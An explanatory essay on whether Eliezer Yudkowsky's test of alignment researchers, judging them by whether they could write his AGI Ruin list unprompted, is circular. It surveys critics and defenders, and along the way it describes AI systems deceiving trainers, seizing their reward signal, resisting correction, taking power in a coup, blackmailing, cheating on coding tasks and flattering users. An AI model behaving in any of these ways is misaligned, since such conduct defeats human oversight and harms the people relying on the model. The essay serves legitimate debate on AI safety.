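# Is it circular to judge AI alignment researchers by whether they can write the pessimists' list of dangers?

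## What is the test, and where does it come from?

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. They also disagree about who is competent to judge. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has worked on the problem since the early 2000s, published a list of 43 points on why he expects AGI to kill everyone. Near the end he wrote that someone is his peer if they can write such a list without first getting the points from somebody else. The generation test is to judge researchers by whether they can produce the important difficulties on their own. Critics call it circular because Yudkowsky also wrote the list that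 researchers' answers are judged against.

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI's history, the founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only over the next few years that aligning such a system would be a problem. From 2013 to 2018 the institute worked mainly on foundational mathematics. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research or the wider field's would succeed in time, and MIRI now campaigns for a halt to AI development until somebody solves alignment. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made that case in a 2025 book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary with a call for "all hands on deck".

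MIRI's staff are more pessimistic than most people who worry about AI. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that they expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who in 2024 put the risk at more than 50%. Yudkowsky aims his test at researchers who already take the danger seriously but, in his view, have not seen where the difficulty lies.

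### How the list is built

Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of his own blog posts. He admits in the preamble to MIRI's copy that he had "several times failed" to write a well-organised version and was settling for a poorly organised one. He assumes readers already know two ideas. Orthogonality is the thesis that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation.

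He sets the bar for success low. An AGI that performs one enormous engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people would satisfy him. Nor does he call alignment impossible: with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His claim is that nobody has the textbook and that the field is not on course to do without it. The 43 points fall into three parts:

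- Points 1 to 9 give the strategic premises. People must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a failure at that level leaves nobody to try again. They also face a time limit, since more and more actors will become able to build AGI. A weak and safe system does not help, because it cannot stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.
- Points 10 to 36 give the technical difficulties. Developers have to train a system in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Training a system hard on some measure of success does not make that measure the system's own goal. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down, conflicts with what most goals give it reason to do. Researchers cannot see what a system is thinking, and schemes for setting AIs to check each other, or for confining one, fail against systems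 that are capable enough.
- Points 37 to 43 are about the people in the field and the state of their work.

Yudkowsky begins to set up the test in point 3, where he writes that part of the danger is the lack of any authority to tell researchers which problems are "key" and fatal to get wrong. They have to judge each difficulty's centrality, or how much it matters to whether alignment succeeds, with no list of correct answers to check their judgement against.

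### What points 37 to 43 claim

Point 37 describes young scientists and entrepreneurs who take on a hard problem optimistically, ignore the veterans' warnings, and become pessimistic veterans themselves after they fail. Yudkowsky argues that the first serious failure with AGI will kill everyone, so the field will never have veterans of that kind. He wants newcomers to adopt the veterans' pessimism in advance.

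In point 38 he writes that most people in the existing field of AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish. He says the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from the rest, and that a billion dollars of extra funding would buy mostly noise. If he is right, publications, grants and jobs reveal little about who does good work, and a funder or a student needs some other way to tell.

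In point 39 he says of himself, "I figured this stuff out using the null string as input". The null string is a programmer's term for an empty piece of text, so he means that nobody had to argue him into seeing the problems. He has little hope that people who waited for someone else's persuasive argument will do real alignment work. Lethal difficulties are problems that he expects to kill everyone if they are still unsolved when powerful AI arrives. He concedes that the ability to notice them unaided is "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery to me", and that he does not know how to train it into others. He guesses that it has something to do with security mindset, refusing to play out scripts, and being able to work in a field that is in chaos.

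In point 40, Yudkowsky says a rich funder can't simply hire brilliant people from other fields, even at $5 million apiece. Celebrated scientists mostly earned their reputations in fields with tight feedback loops, where people soon learn which results are good, and they may do much worse without that help. They would not know where the real difficulties are, and he adds that the funders could not tell either "without me standing over their shoulders evaluating everything". He makes some allowance for gifted people in their twenties who have done the reading. He also has more hope for large payments made after good work is done, though somebody would still have to decide which work was good.

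The test is in point 41, where Yudkowsky writes that "reading this document cannot make somebody a core alignment researcher". He says that takes the ability to "spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He is sure that some of his analysis is mistaken, and he says that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the document before he published it. The test requires writing the list without having seen it, so nobody who has read it can now take the test in its original form.

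Twenty-one years after Yudkowsky started, and seven years after others in effective altruism (a charitable movement that funds much of this research) took notice, he was still the one writing the list. He concludes that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that". In points 42 and 43, he says that there is no plan for survival he cannot immediately break by pointing out its holes, and that most organisations have no plan at all because he has not found the time to yell at them. In a world that was going to survive, he argues, key people would look for flaws in their own plans, and pointing out lethal problems would earn nobody special status because ordinary geniuses would do it all the time. He therefore thinks the skill is within human reach but that this civilisation has failed to produce it.

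### A skill, its owner and a silence

Three claims run together in these points, and a reader could accept any one of them without the others.

Yudkowsky's claim about skill is that noticing lethal difficulties unaided is a different ability from understanding them once somebody has explained them, and that core research requires it. This hypothesis would gain support if researchers who found difficulties early went on to do better work, but he offers no such data. He also treats surveying the whole problem and correcting errors in somebody else's survey as one ability. That is far from obvious, since many people are good at finding flaws in an argument but poor at surveying a field.

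Yudkowsky says that he has the skill and doubts that anybody else can do what he did. Even if the skill is real and necessary, a claim about who has it needs evidence about particular people, and on his own account neither the field nor its funders can supply that evidence. The claim therefore rests on his judgement, which opens the test to the charge of circularity.

His main evidence that the skill is so rare is that nobody else had published such a list. How much that proves depends on how likely a capable person was to publish one. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people could have written the list and that each had an independent one-in-five chance of publishing it over those years. The chance that none of them did would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the absence of other lists would be decent evidence that no such group existed. If each had only a one-in-fifty chance,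 the figure would be about 82%, and the absence would be very weak evidence.

Yudkowsky considers one innocent explanation for why nobody else wrote the list, that somebody knew it all but could not write comprehensibly, and he is not hopeful about it. Other capable people may have thought some of the points wrong or minor, published their own versions piecemeal, or assumed that he would do the job. His own case suggests that even someone able to write the list was unlikely to do so. He had the ability, by hypothesis, but he had other things to do, failed at several attempts, and went about five years without writing it up. Critics also dispute that others were as silent as he believed, which can be checked against the record.

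### Security mindset

The idea that competence shows itself unprompted predates the list and comes from computer security. In his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, Bruce Schneier, who wrote a leading cryptography textbook, described buying an ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote down. He explained that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He thought this habit was far harder to teach than cryptography, but he admired a University of Washington course that was trying, and he wrote that anyone can practise by taking an attacker's point of view.

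Yudkowsky took up the term in two fictional dialogues in November 2017, in which a security professional called Coral instructs a philanthropist called Amber. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral calls the easier half of the skill "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that somebody will steal the file of users' passwords, so he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Coral objects that the computer can still reconstruct the passwords, and an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Somebody with the deeper skill gets rid of the assumption that nobody can read the file, instead of defending it. He stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password, so the system stays secure even if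 an attacker reads the file.

Coral places the "happy innocents" below both levels. They picture how their system will work and never ask how it might fail. Her example is the amateur who invents Fast XOR, a cipher that combines a message with one repeated password and that any expert can break easily. When asked what could go wrong, he says the cipher is so strong that a user who loses the password will never recover the data. This is a small generation test. Unlike in the alignment version, anyone who doubts Coral's low opinion of the amateur can check it by watching an expert read his messages.

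Amber asks how Coral knows that she has the deep skill herself and is not overrating her own ability. Coral gives no test, but she warns timid readers against underrating themselves and says that overconfident people will be overconfident whatever anyone advises. For training, she suggests writing down every factual assumption on which a system's safety rests and asking whether one really believes it. When Amber asks if this trains the skill, she replies "Maaaybe?" and says that she is wildly guessing. Yudkowsky had thus made in substance the same admission more than four years before point 39.

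The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is even closer to the later list and already contains most of points 38 and 40. Amber has invested in a company that plans to build drones that trade goods, and its head, Mr. Topaz, dismisses worries that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money. Without meeting him, Coral rules him out, because she thinks people who do not show even ordinary paranoia "spontaneously on their own cognizance without external prompting" cannot do security at all. She holds that the skill is separate from general intelligence and that an outside adviser cannot make up for a leader who lacks it. She also holds that people who have the skill can see when others lack it, while people without it struggle to tell an expert from a smooth talker, so investors cannot help find the right person.

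Coral does offer Amber evidence that does not rest on her own authority. Many commercial websites require a capital letter and a digit in each password, when a long run of ordinary words would be harder to guess. A reader who had worked in fraud prevention was not persuaded by this kind of argument. Commenting under the forum copy of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the reader pointed out that companies lose a tiny fraction of their yearly costs to fraud and may be right not to spend what the experts want. The reader accepted that security experts find real flaws, but questioned their judgment of which flaws matter most. The same objection would apply to a long list of real but minor dangers.

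### "Show me what you've broken"

A more demanding standard appears on Arbital, a reference website that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* advises people who want to demonstrate competence in computer security, cryptography or alignment to expose "technically demonstrable flaws" in existing solutions before trying to solve whole problems themselves. The title comes from Schneier, who observed that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break.

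*AI safety mindset*, a longer companion page that Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital in 2017, explains how to apply this. It suggests asking self-described experts whether they have a record of finding structural flaws in safety proposals, and whether they have done so in a domain precise enough to settle whether the flaws were real. Yudkowsky's model case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's makers would control the signal and so train it to do what they wanted. Hutter's student Nick Hay noticed that AIXI could collect more reward by seizing the signal for itself. Because Hutter had specified the design exactly, he could not reply that he had meant something else, and everybody could agree that Hay was right.

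MIRI put its recruits through a similar exercise. A new researcher had to write a short program that would either do something useful or destroy the world if run on an imaginary computer with unlimited power. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would do. They were judging a fixed program, whose behaviour did not depend on their opinion of its author.

One commenter on the shorter page called the standard "at best debatable" for alignment. The commenter argued that skill at breaking ciphers is the natural credential in cryptography because usually the best anyone can say for a cipher is that nobody has broken it yet. In alignment, the commenter said, researchers can say much more about why a design should work.

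The standard of proof loosened between 2017 and 2022. Hay's discovery counted because anyone who understood the mathematics could check it. Most of Yudkowsky's 43 points are about how systems far more capable than any that existed in 2022 would behave, and he argues for them in words, with analogies to human evolution and few formal results. He also can't describe the ability being tested well enough for someone else to look for it directly, so an examiner can judge only the finished answers. To grade them, the examiner must already have a view about which difficulties are real and which are central, and the fullest statement of such a view available was Yudkowsky's own list.

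## What exactly does the circularity charge say?

Critics have mostly attacked the generation test one piece at a time. A commenter under the forum copy of the list complained that Yudkowsky was demanding that people acknowledge he was smarter than they were. Another thought that several points were only his own guesses. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, thinks the questions behind the list are confused. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test the theory behind the list. One has to assemble the full charge of circularity from complaints like these. It contains four arguments, and a reader may accept some and reject others.

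| Objection | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A competent alignment researcher is somebody who can write this list unprompted. Yudkowsky wrote it unprompted. | He is competent, whatever turns out to be true about AI. |
| The judge | Only competent people can tell good answers from bad ones. People prove their competence by giving answers that a competent judge accepts. | Nobody can establish the first judge's competence without assuming it. |
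| One-way evidence | Researchers who reach the same points unprompted confirm the list. Researchers who disagree or stay silent show only that they lack the skill. | Nothing that researchers say or fail to say can count against the list. |
| Apparent consensus | Only people who see the difficulties on the list count as experts. | All experts accept the list, and would accept it even if it were wrong. |

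### Competence by definition

Yudkowsky invites this objection in point 41, where he says the ability to write the list unprompted "is what makes somebody a peer of its author". Read as a definition, this is empty. A flat-earther could likewise define a real geographer as someone who could have written his pamphlet from scratch, and by that definition he would be the leading geographer.

Elsewhere in MIRI's copy of the list, Yudkowsky says that core research "requires" the ability to write it, which reads more like a claim about the world, and he could be wrong. Somebody who would never have written the list might still find a way to make corrigibility work. He also doesn't put himself at the top of the field, since he says he knew he lacked "the physical stamina to be a star researcher". So he treats the ability to write the list as one of the things good research needs.

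The strongest evidence against the objection is Yudkowsky's statement that "It's guaranteed that some of my analysis is mistaken". If competence meant reproducing the list, the ideal candidate would reproduce its mistakes too. But Yudkowsky thinks correcting the list takes the same ability as writing it, so a candidate could pass with a different and better list. On that reading, he is not competent merely by definition. However, someone still has to decide whether a candidate's changes to the list are corrections or new errors.

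### Who marks the answers

Yudkowsky has a low opinion of outsiders' and funders' judgement, so he is the obvious examiner, though nobody has examined him. He already takes that role in point 42, where he describes every plan falling to "Eliezer instantly pointing at the giant visible gaping holes".

Most fields have some version of this regress. Mathematicians referee other mathematicians, and surgeons certify surgeons. Those arrangements stay reliable because some results don't depend on anyone's standing, such as whether patients recover or whether a proof passes a computer check. On Yudkowsky's premises, alignment lacks the most obvious result of that kind, because he expects the first serious failure to leave nobody who could learn from it.

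An argument under the forum copy of the list shows what happens when two people claim authority without such a result to appeal to. A critic wrote that several of Yudkowsky's "true things" were guesses about a technology nobody had seen, and that other researchers' guesses often contradicted them. He ranked his own guesses "far above" Yudkowsky's. When another reader asked how he could say that about someone who had spent decades on the problem, the critic answered that he was senior to Yudkowsky in age and academic credentials. He conceded that it "gets rather complicated" for an outsider trying to decide which of them was more likely to be right. That understates the problem, because point 40 gives the outsider a reason to discount academic credentials, and the critic's view gives the outsider a reason to discount Yudkowsky's decades of work.

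But in places Yudkowsky evidently wants readers to judge for themselves. In point 42 he mocks effective altruists who are too "modest" to trust their own judgement when they see apparent holes in what serious-looking people believe. He also calls the holes in other people's plans visible, and if readers can see a hole once somebody points it out, they can inspect it without taking his word. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who joined the argument about seniority, said it was good for alignment researchers to feel free to trust their own technical intuitions over a more senior colleague's. He thought the field would hardly advance if most people didn't try to build their own models.

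This weakens the objection for particular flaws, but not for judgments about which flaws are central. When Yudkowsky points out a gap in a plan, a reader can often see it. It is much harder to see whether the gap is fatal or easy to fix, and a judge has to know that to say whether a researcher has found the important difficulties.

### Evidence that counts in only one direction

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic complaint about this pattern. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he described how followers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler in the Vienna of 1919 found confirmation of their theories everywhere. They could also explain why anyone disagreed with them. Marxists attributed it to class interest, and Freudians to untreated repressions. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained the case at once,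 without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to that experience.

The final part of the list contains several explanations of this kind. Yudkowsky attributes optimists' hope to "bright-eyed total ignorance" in point 37, and he attributes other researchers' choice of problems to a wish to "appear to succeed" in point 38. In point 43, he says that when people answer a warning by asking how anyone can be sure, it is a sign that this is not a world that survives. He also counts other people's silence as evidence against them.

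Explaining why people are wrong is not a fallacy in itself. Some scientists who doubted that smoking causes cancer were paid by tobacco companies, and it was reasonable to say so as long as someone had also shown that smoking does cause cancer. Yudkowsky devotes 36 of his 43 points to arguments about AI and the strategic situation, and a critic can answer those without discussing anyone's character. A defender commits a fallacy by meeting such an answer with point 37 or 38 instead of a counterargument. Bensinger did not do this. When the reader who had defended Yudkowsky's decades of experience likened the critic to opponents of vaccination, Bensinger objected that vaccines had existed for 200 years, while alignment was a young field in which sceptics deserved a different kind of hearing. Under MIRI's list on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter told readers who disagreed with it, "that's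 pretty important! Share your thoughts."

Yudkowsky's certainty that he has made some mistakes is also evidence against this objection, though weaker than it looks. An author can be confident of each statement in a long work and still expect an error somewhere. Suppose Yudkowsky were 95% sure of each of his 43 points and the errors were independent. The chance that at least one point was wrong would be about 89%, yet he would enter each dispute over a particular point believing he was very probably right. He also says that his mistakes are "not necessarily in a hopeful direction", so his admission doesn't imply that things are better than he thinks.

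How much an error would matter depends on how the points fit together. Most of the technical points are separate obstacles, so removing a few would leave the rest in place. The admission would be devastating if, as one commenter assumed, the list were roughly 42 statements that all had to be true for humanity to be doomed. The commenter found it unlikely that all of them were. The strategic premises do depend more on one another. For example, if developers get several tries at aligning a dangerous system, much of the argument that follows loses its force. A mistake there would do far more damage than a mistake in a remark about interpretability.

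Yudkowsky would have a stronger safeguard if he said in advance which kind of disagreement would lower his confidence in the list. He comes closest when he allows that a capable person might be unable to write clearly. Finding such a person would change his estimate of how many capable people exist, but would give him no reason to doubt the list.

### Why would anyone else write it down?

The evidence Yudkowsky relies on most heavily is that nobody else wrote such a list, and Eric Rogstad questioned it on Twitter soon after the list appeared. Rogstad said he was confused by a remark that it was a bad sign that "it keeps being literally him doing this stuff". He saw the list as a collection of Yudkowsky's thoughts on why safe AI is hard, and asked why anyone else would write that. If the complaint was that nobody else wrote about why safe AI is hard, he asked, what was wrong with Nick Bostrom's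 2014 book *Superintelligence* or the posts about AI on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes? He also asked whether the list contained anything new. He thought it was probably useful to gather the points in one place, but said people don't normally look at a useful summary and wonder why nobody else wrote it.

Bensinger answered in the voice of his "shoulder Eliezer", an imaginary Yudkowsky who is blunter than Bensinger and with whom he agrees about alignment. The answer begins, "The list is true, to the best of my knowledge", and adds that its details matter. If there is a correct list of the things that are about to kill everyone, many people ought to be trying to write it, and it is alarming that only one person did. Rogstad had said that he couldn't see why anyone would feel this dismay, and Bensinger's answer does explain it, given the premise that the list is true.

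It cannot persuade somebody who doubts the list, because the doubter wants to know whether the list is an accurate map of the problem or one man's view of it. For the doubter, the fact that nobody else wrote the list may even be evidence against it. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that the list is accurate and a 70% chance that it is mostly Yudkowsky's personal outlook. If it is accurate, the reader thinks there was an even chance that somebody else would have written it by 2022. If it is a personal outlook, almost certainly nobody else would have. On these illustrative figures, learning that nobody else wrote it should lower the reader's confidence in the list from 30% to about 18%. Bensinger starts out convinced that the list is true, so he can reason just as properly from the same fact to the conclusion that the field is in a terrible state.

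### Experts who all agree

Another philosopher, Antony Flew, gave the standard example of a definition protecting a claim. In *Thinking About Thinking* (1975), he imagined a Scotsman who reads about a dreadful crime in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse crime by a man from Aberdeen and declares that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. He has kept his claim by changing what counts as a Scotsman, so no one can use it any longer to predict how people in Scotland will behave.

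The same move can produce a consensus about AI. Suppose only twenty of a hundred alignment researchers could have written the list, and all twenty believe it. If only people who could have written the list count as experts, the experts are unanimous. They would be unanimous even if the list were badly wrong, because the eighty who might have said so do not count. An outsider therefore cannot treat their agreement as evidence that the list is right.

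Yudkowsky himself doesn't appeal to consensus, since he recognises only one person who could have written the list. The objection applies to anyone who tells a newcomer that the people who really understand alignment are all pessimists. Yudkowsky also raises a version of it against optimists. He says in point 38 that the field "has been selected to contain people who go to work in that field anyways", despite problems he thinks they can't solve. If people who think a problem is hopeless tend not to work on it, a survey of those who do will be too optimistic. This kind of selection makes a group's agreement less informative, whether its members are optimists or pessimists.

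The force of the objection depends on what a candidate must accept to count as an expert. One commenter had been warning MIRI since 2004 against trying to build a safe AI and had drawn up a somewhat similar set of dangers, but still put the chance of a good outcome nearer 20% than 1%, because there seemed to be various ways out. If candidates only have to identify the difficulties, people like this commenter qualify, and the experts can disagree about whether humanity will survive. Their average opinion would then be worth something. If candidates must also agree that the difficulties are lethal, the test excludes the people who would have disagreed.

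### Failing by design

The four objections so far concern people who might agree or disagree with particular points. Turner's objection is more fundamental, because he rejects the terms in which Yudkowsky poses the problem. He discussed this dispute in an August 2026 interview, which is linked from the forum copy of MIRI's list. In the same interview he discussed his separate fight inside Google DeepMind against the company's AI deal with the Pentagon, which he also describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

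In a comment on the list, Turner wrote that reading it had made him more optimistic. He had come to see how vague many of the classic arguments were, and how many were disguised analogies with evolution. He thinks the list's questions are unreasonable as well as its answers, so he did not want to call it overconfident. He explained that the word would imply that the answers are extreme but the questions are reasonable, including the question of whether deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while hiding different aims) is the default. He wrote that the list's language "assigns short encodings to confused and incorrect ideas", a reference to data compression, in which common messages get the shortest codes. Somebody who learns Yudkowsky's vocabulary will find Yudkowsky's ideas easier to express than rival ones, and may mistake that convenience for insight.

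This is a problem for the generation test. The examiner looks for the difficulties on the list, described in the list's terms. A researcher who thinks those terms are confused will not write those difficulties down, and so will fail whether or not the criticism is correct.

Two other commenters show what such a researcher's answers might look like, and both would score close to zero if marked against the list. One expected future AI to consist of many modular services, each slightly more powerful than the last, so that there would be many alignment problems and not one. To this commenter, asking how hard "the problem" was seemed like asking how hard it is, in some absolute sense, to build a car. The other disagreed with the list in multiple places and decided against writing a point-by-point reply. This commenter traced the disagreements to a different account of how values form in a mind,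 in which human values are less fragile than they seem when people introspect. Readers would need that account to judge the disagreements, and the commenter had not yet managed to write it up properly.

In the 1770s most chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from whatever burned. If an examiner of the time had asked for the central difficulties in phlogiston theory, someone who had concluded, as Antoine Lavoisier did, that phlogiston didn't exist would have given a poor answer. A crank who knew no chemistry would have given an equally poor one, and the examiner might not have been able to tell the two apart. Turner's objection likewise shows little more than that a failing mark is ambiguous when the candidate has a different framework. To show that Yudkowsky's concepts are mistaken in the way phlogiston was, Turner would have to argue about AI.

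Yudkowsky's remark about fixing flaws supports Turner here. If the questions are confused, then noticing the confusion is the kind of basic work that point 41 demands, and Turner has passed. But he could not prove this to an examiner who found the questions clear. Turner's own advice carries a similar risk. He urges new researchers not to spend much time absorbing the list's way of thinking, and those who follow this advice will find it hard to notice if he is wrong about it. He does tell them to consider whether he is right and to think for themselves.

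### A forecast and a test of people

People often use the word "unfalsifiable" in arguments about Yudkowsky, and they can mean two different things by it. They can mean that no observation could show a forecast about AI to be wrong, or that nothing could show that a test of researchers had passed or failed the wrong person. Most published criticism concerns the forecast.

Barnett and colleagues make that criticism at length. They founded Mechanize, and they open by saying that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They are criticizing the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods produce AIs with alien preferences, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about how training works should also predict something about the weaker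 systems that people can study now, and that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. Their online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks, and chatbots that flatter users or drive them into delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human. They point out that Hitler was a real person, so a chatbot that praises him is poor evidence of an alien mind. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that good behaviour proves little, because developers trained chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science" and compare this discounting of good behaviour to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies are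 consistent with a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in such a plot without some specific sign of it.

Their case contains some tension. They say that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill people, which they say users rarely if ever see. If the second claim is right, the theory does predict something about present systems, and the evidence counts against it. They reconcile the two claims by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret the theory whenever awkward evidence appears or stated it too vaguely to rule anything out. That is an accusation about how two people handle evidence, and supporting it would require comparing what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before and after particular discoveries.

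The essay by Barnett and colleagues drew several replies after a reader posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. One commenter argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter said that if a person can work out how a system might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a smarter system will work it out too. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce bad behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss it as contrived. So optimists can also make their position immune to evidence. Another reader replied elsewhere that success in aligning weak models has no bearing on the first critical try with a strong one. This may be true, but it also implies that good results from today's systems should change nobody's mind, which is what Barnett and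 colleagues were complaining about.

Still, the forecast is strictly falsifiable. If somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods and people survive, Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. But the decisive evidence would come too late to be useful, and if they were right, nobody would be left to see it. Some claims in the list can be tested much earlier, and *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* revisited them in April of that year.

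Barnett and colleagues don't discuss who is fit to do alignment research, and their argument would not settle that question. Yudkowsky might be wrong about the danger and still be unusually good at finding flaws in other people's plans, or he might be right that AI will kill everyone while his test excludes the people most likely to prevent it.

Observation could also show that the test of people is wrong. Point 41 implies that somebody who could not have written the list will not do core alignment work. If such a person did do it, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about what the work requires. But a defender could always reply that anyone who succeeds must have had the ability all along, which is Flew's "no true Scotsman" fallacy. To rule out that reply, an examiner would have to record who passed and who failed before anyone knew how their research turned out.

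## Does it answer the charge to say the test measures generating, not agreeing?

Defenders of the generation test reply that it measures whether researchers can find dangers without help, not whether they share Yudkowsky's opinions. Noticing a flaw that nobody has pointed out is much harder than agreeing with a finished argument, and new research depends on people who can do it. On this account, Yudkowsky's list is one example of what such a person might write.

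### Finding a flaw nobody has pointed out

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the list point by point in *On AGI Ruin* (2022). He says that reading it is different from being able to recreate its arguments, or to produce similar ones about things Yudkowsky never mentioned. Suppose two trainee bridge inspectors both understand every entry in a report on a bridge's twelve faults. At the next bridge, one finds a kind of crack that the report did not cover, and the other finds nothing. Their employer could not have predicted this by asking whether they agreed with the report.

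Alignment researchers will have to judge designs that nobody has built yet, and no existing list can cover all the ways those designs might fail. Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, rejects the test in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) but accepts much of the reasoning behind it. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions. If so, it badly needs people who can spot trouble by reasoning alone.

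Yudkowsky treats correcting the list and writing it as one ability, so a candidate could also pass by submitting corrections or a different set of difficulties. The list would then be a sample answer that students aren't expected to copy.

Mowshowitz agrees with most of the list but offers a correction to point 13, where Yudkowsky argues that many problems won't show up in weak systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well on the surface to deceive its programmers, which he says will appear at the superintelligent level. Mowshowitz answers that people, dogs and cats already do this, so it should be easy to produce in a weak and safe system. Christiano objected to the same passage on similar grounds, arguing that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance.

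This correction raises a problem for point 41. Mowshowitz says that he doesn't work in AI safety and lacks technical knowledge of it, yet he found a fault that a leading researcher also found. Perhaps correcting the list is easier than writing it, in which case Yudkowsky was wrong to treat the two as one ability. Or perhaps Mowshowitz has the rare ability. He hints at this when he says that he once had no security mindset and that Yudkowsky has trained him in it "a substantial amount" through examples over the years. If so, people can learn the ability, and Yudkowsky has already taught it to someone without knowing how.

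### People who find dangers but expect better odds

If the test really measures generating, some people who reject Yudkowsky's conclusion ought to pass it. There are at least three plausible candidates.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, is the commenter who had been warning MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, since 2004 and had drawn up a similar set of dangers. He does not seem to have waited for Yudkowsky to persuade him, and he says that until recently he was consistently the more pessimistic of the two. Yet he put the chance of a good outcome at around 20%, not 1%, which is a large difference between two people who see many of the same dangers. Both are still very pessimistic, so Dai's case shows only that a person can find the difficulties without thinking them almost certainly fatal.

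Christiano is a harder case for Yudkowsky's defenders, because he disagrees about much more. He lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agrees that there is a good chance AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally make it want the reward. He adds that, at some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training to preserve their influence.

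In several of his disagreements, Christiano tries to correct the list. He says Yudkowsky often shifts between two claims, that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano accepts the first and rejects the second. He also thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training an AI, because developers can shape training deliberately, and that animal breeding would be a better one. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible would probably stay that way across the present range of human behaviour, and that the process might break down only far beyond it.

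Point 41 commits Yudkowsky to saying that anyone who can find and fix basic flaws in the list is his peer. If even one of these corrections is both right and basic, Christiano passes. To fail him, a defender of the test must show that the corrections are wrong or minor, which requires an argument about AI.

Christiano has also produced difficulties of his own. In December 2021, ARC published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. Christiano says the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. He estimates that about half of the ten overlap with the list. One of the ten concerns a proposal to encourage honesty by rewarding an AI for answering quickly, on the theory that the truth is the quickest answer to compute. He explains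 that the AI might instead search for another way to answer questions, and might settle on a slow one because slow procedures are quicker to find. Rewarding speed would then fail to secure honesty.

The third candidate is Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment. She commented under the list that she hadn't learned much new from it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Yudkowsky had been publishing on the subject for two decades and she could have picked up many of the points from him. Her disagreement with point 22 is stronger evidence. Yudkowsky argues there that general intelligence has a relatively simple core but alignment does not. Kosoy replied that a large part of what people want to teach an AI is simple too, namely to find another agent and work out what it values. If intelligence has a simple core, she argued, then "agents" and "values" are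 natural concepts for much the same reason.

Another commenter objected that people are barely coherent, so it could be vastly harder to work out what a human brain wants than what a coherent machine wants. Kosoy answered that an incoherent person's preferences are only roughly defined, so an AI needs to infer them only roughly. They could argue about this without first settling who was qualified. A reader can follow the exchange and form a view, though it takes some expertise to say whether Kosoy has found a basic flaw or a side issue.

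### Does Yudkowsky treat them as peers?

When Yudkowsky published the list, he wrote that humanity had only one person who could produce such a document, although Dai had been warning MIRI for 18 years and ARC's report had been out for six months. A commenter objected that he had overlooked people who could have written it but thought they had better things to do, including Christiano and Nate Soares of MIRI.

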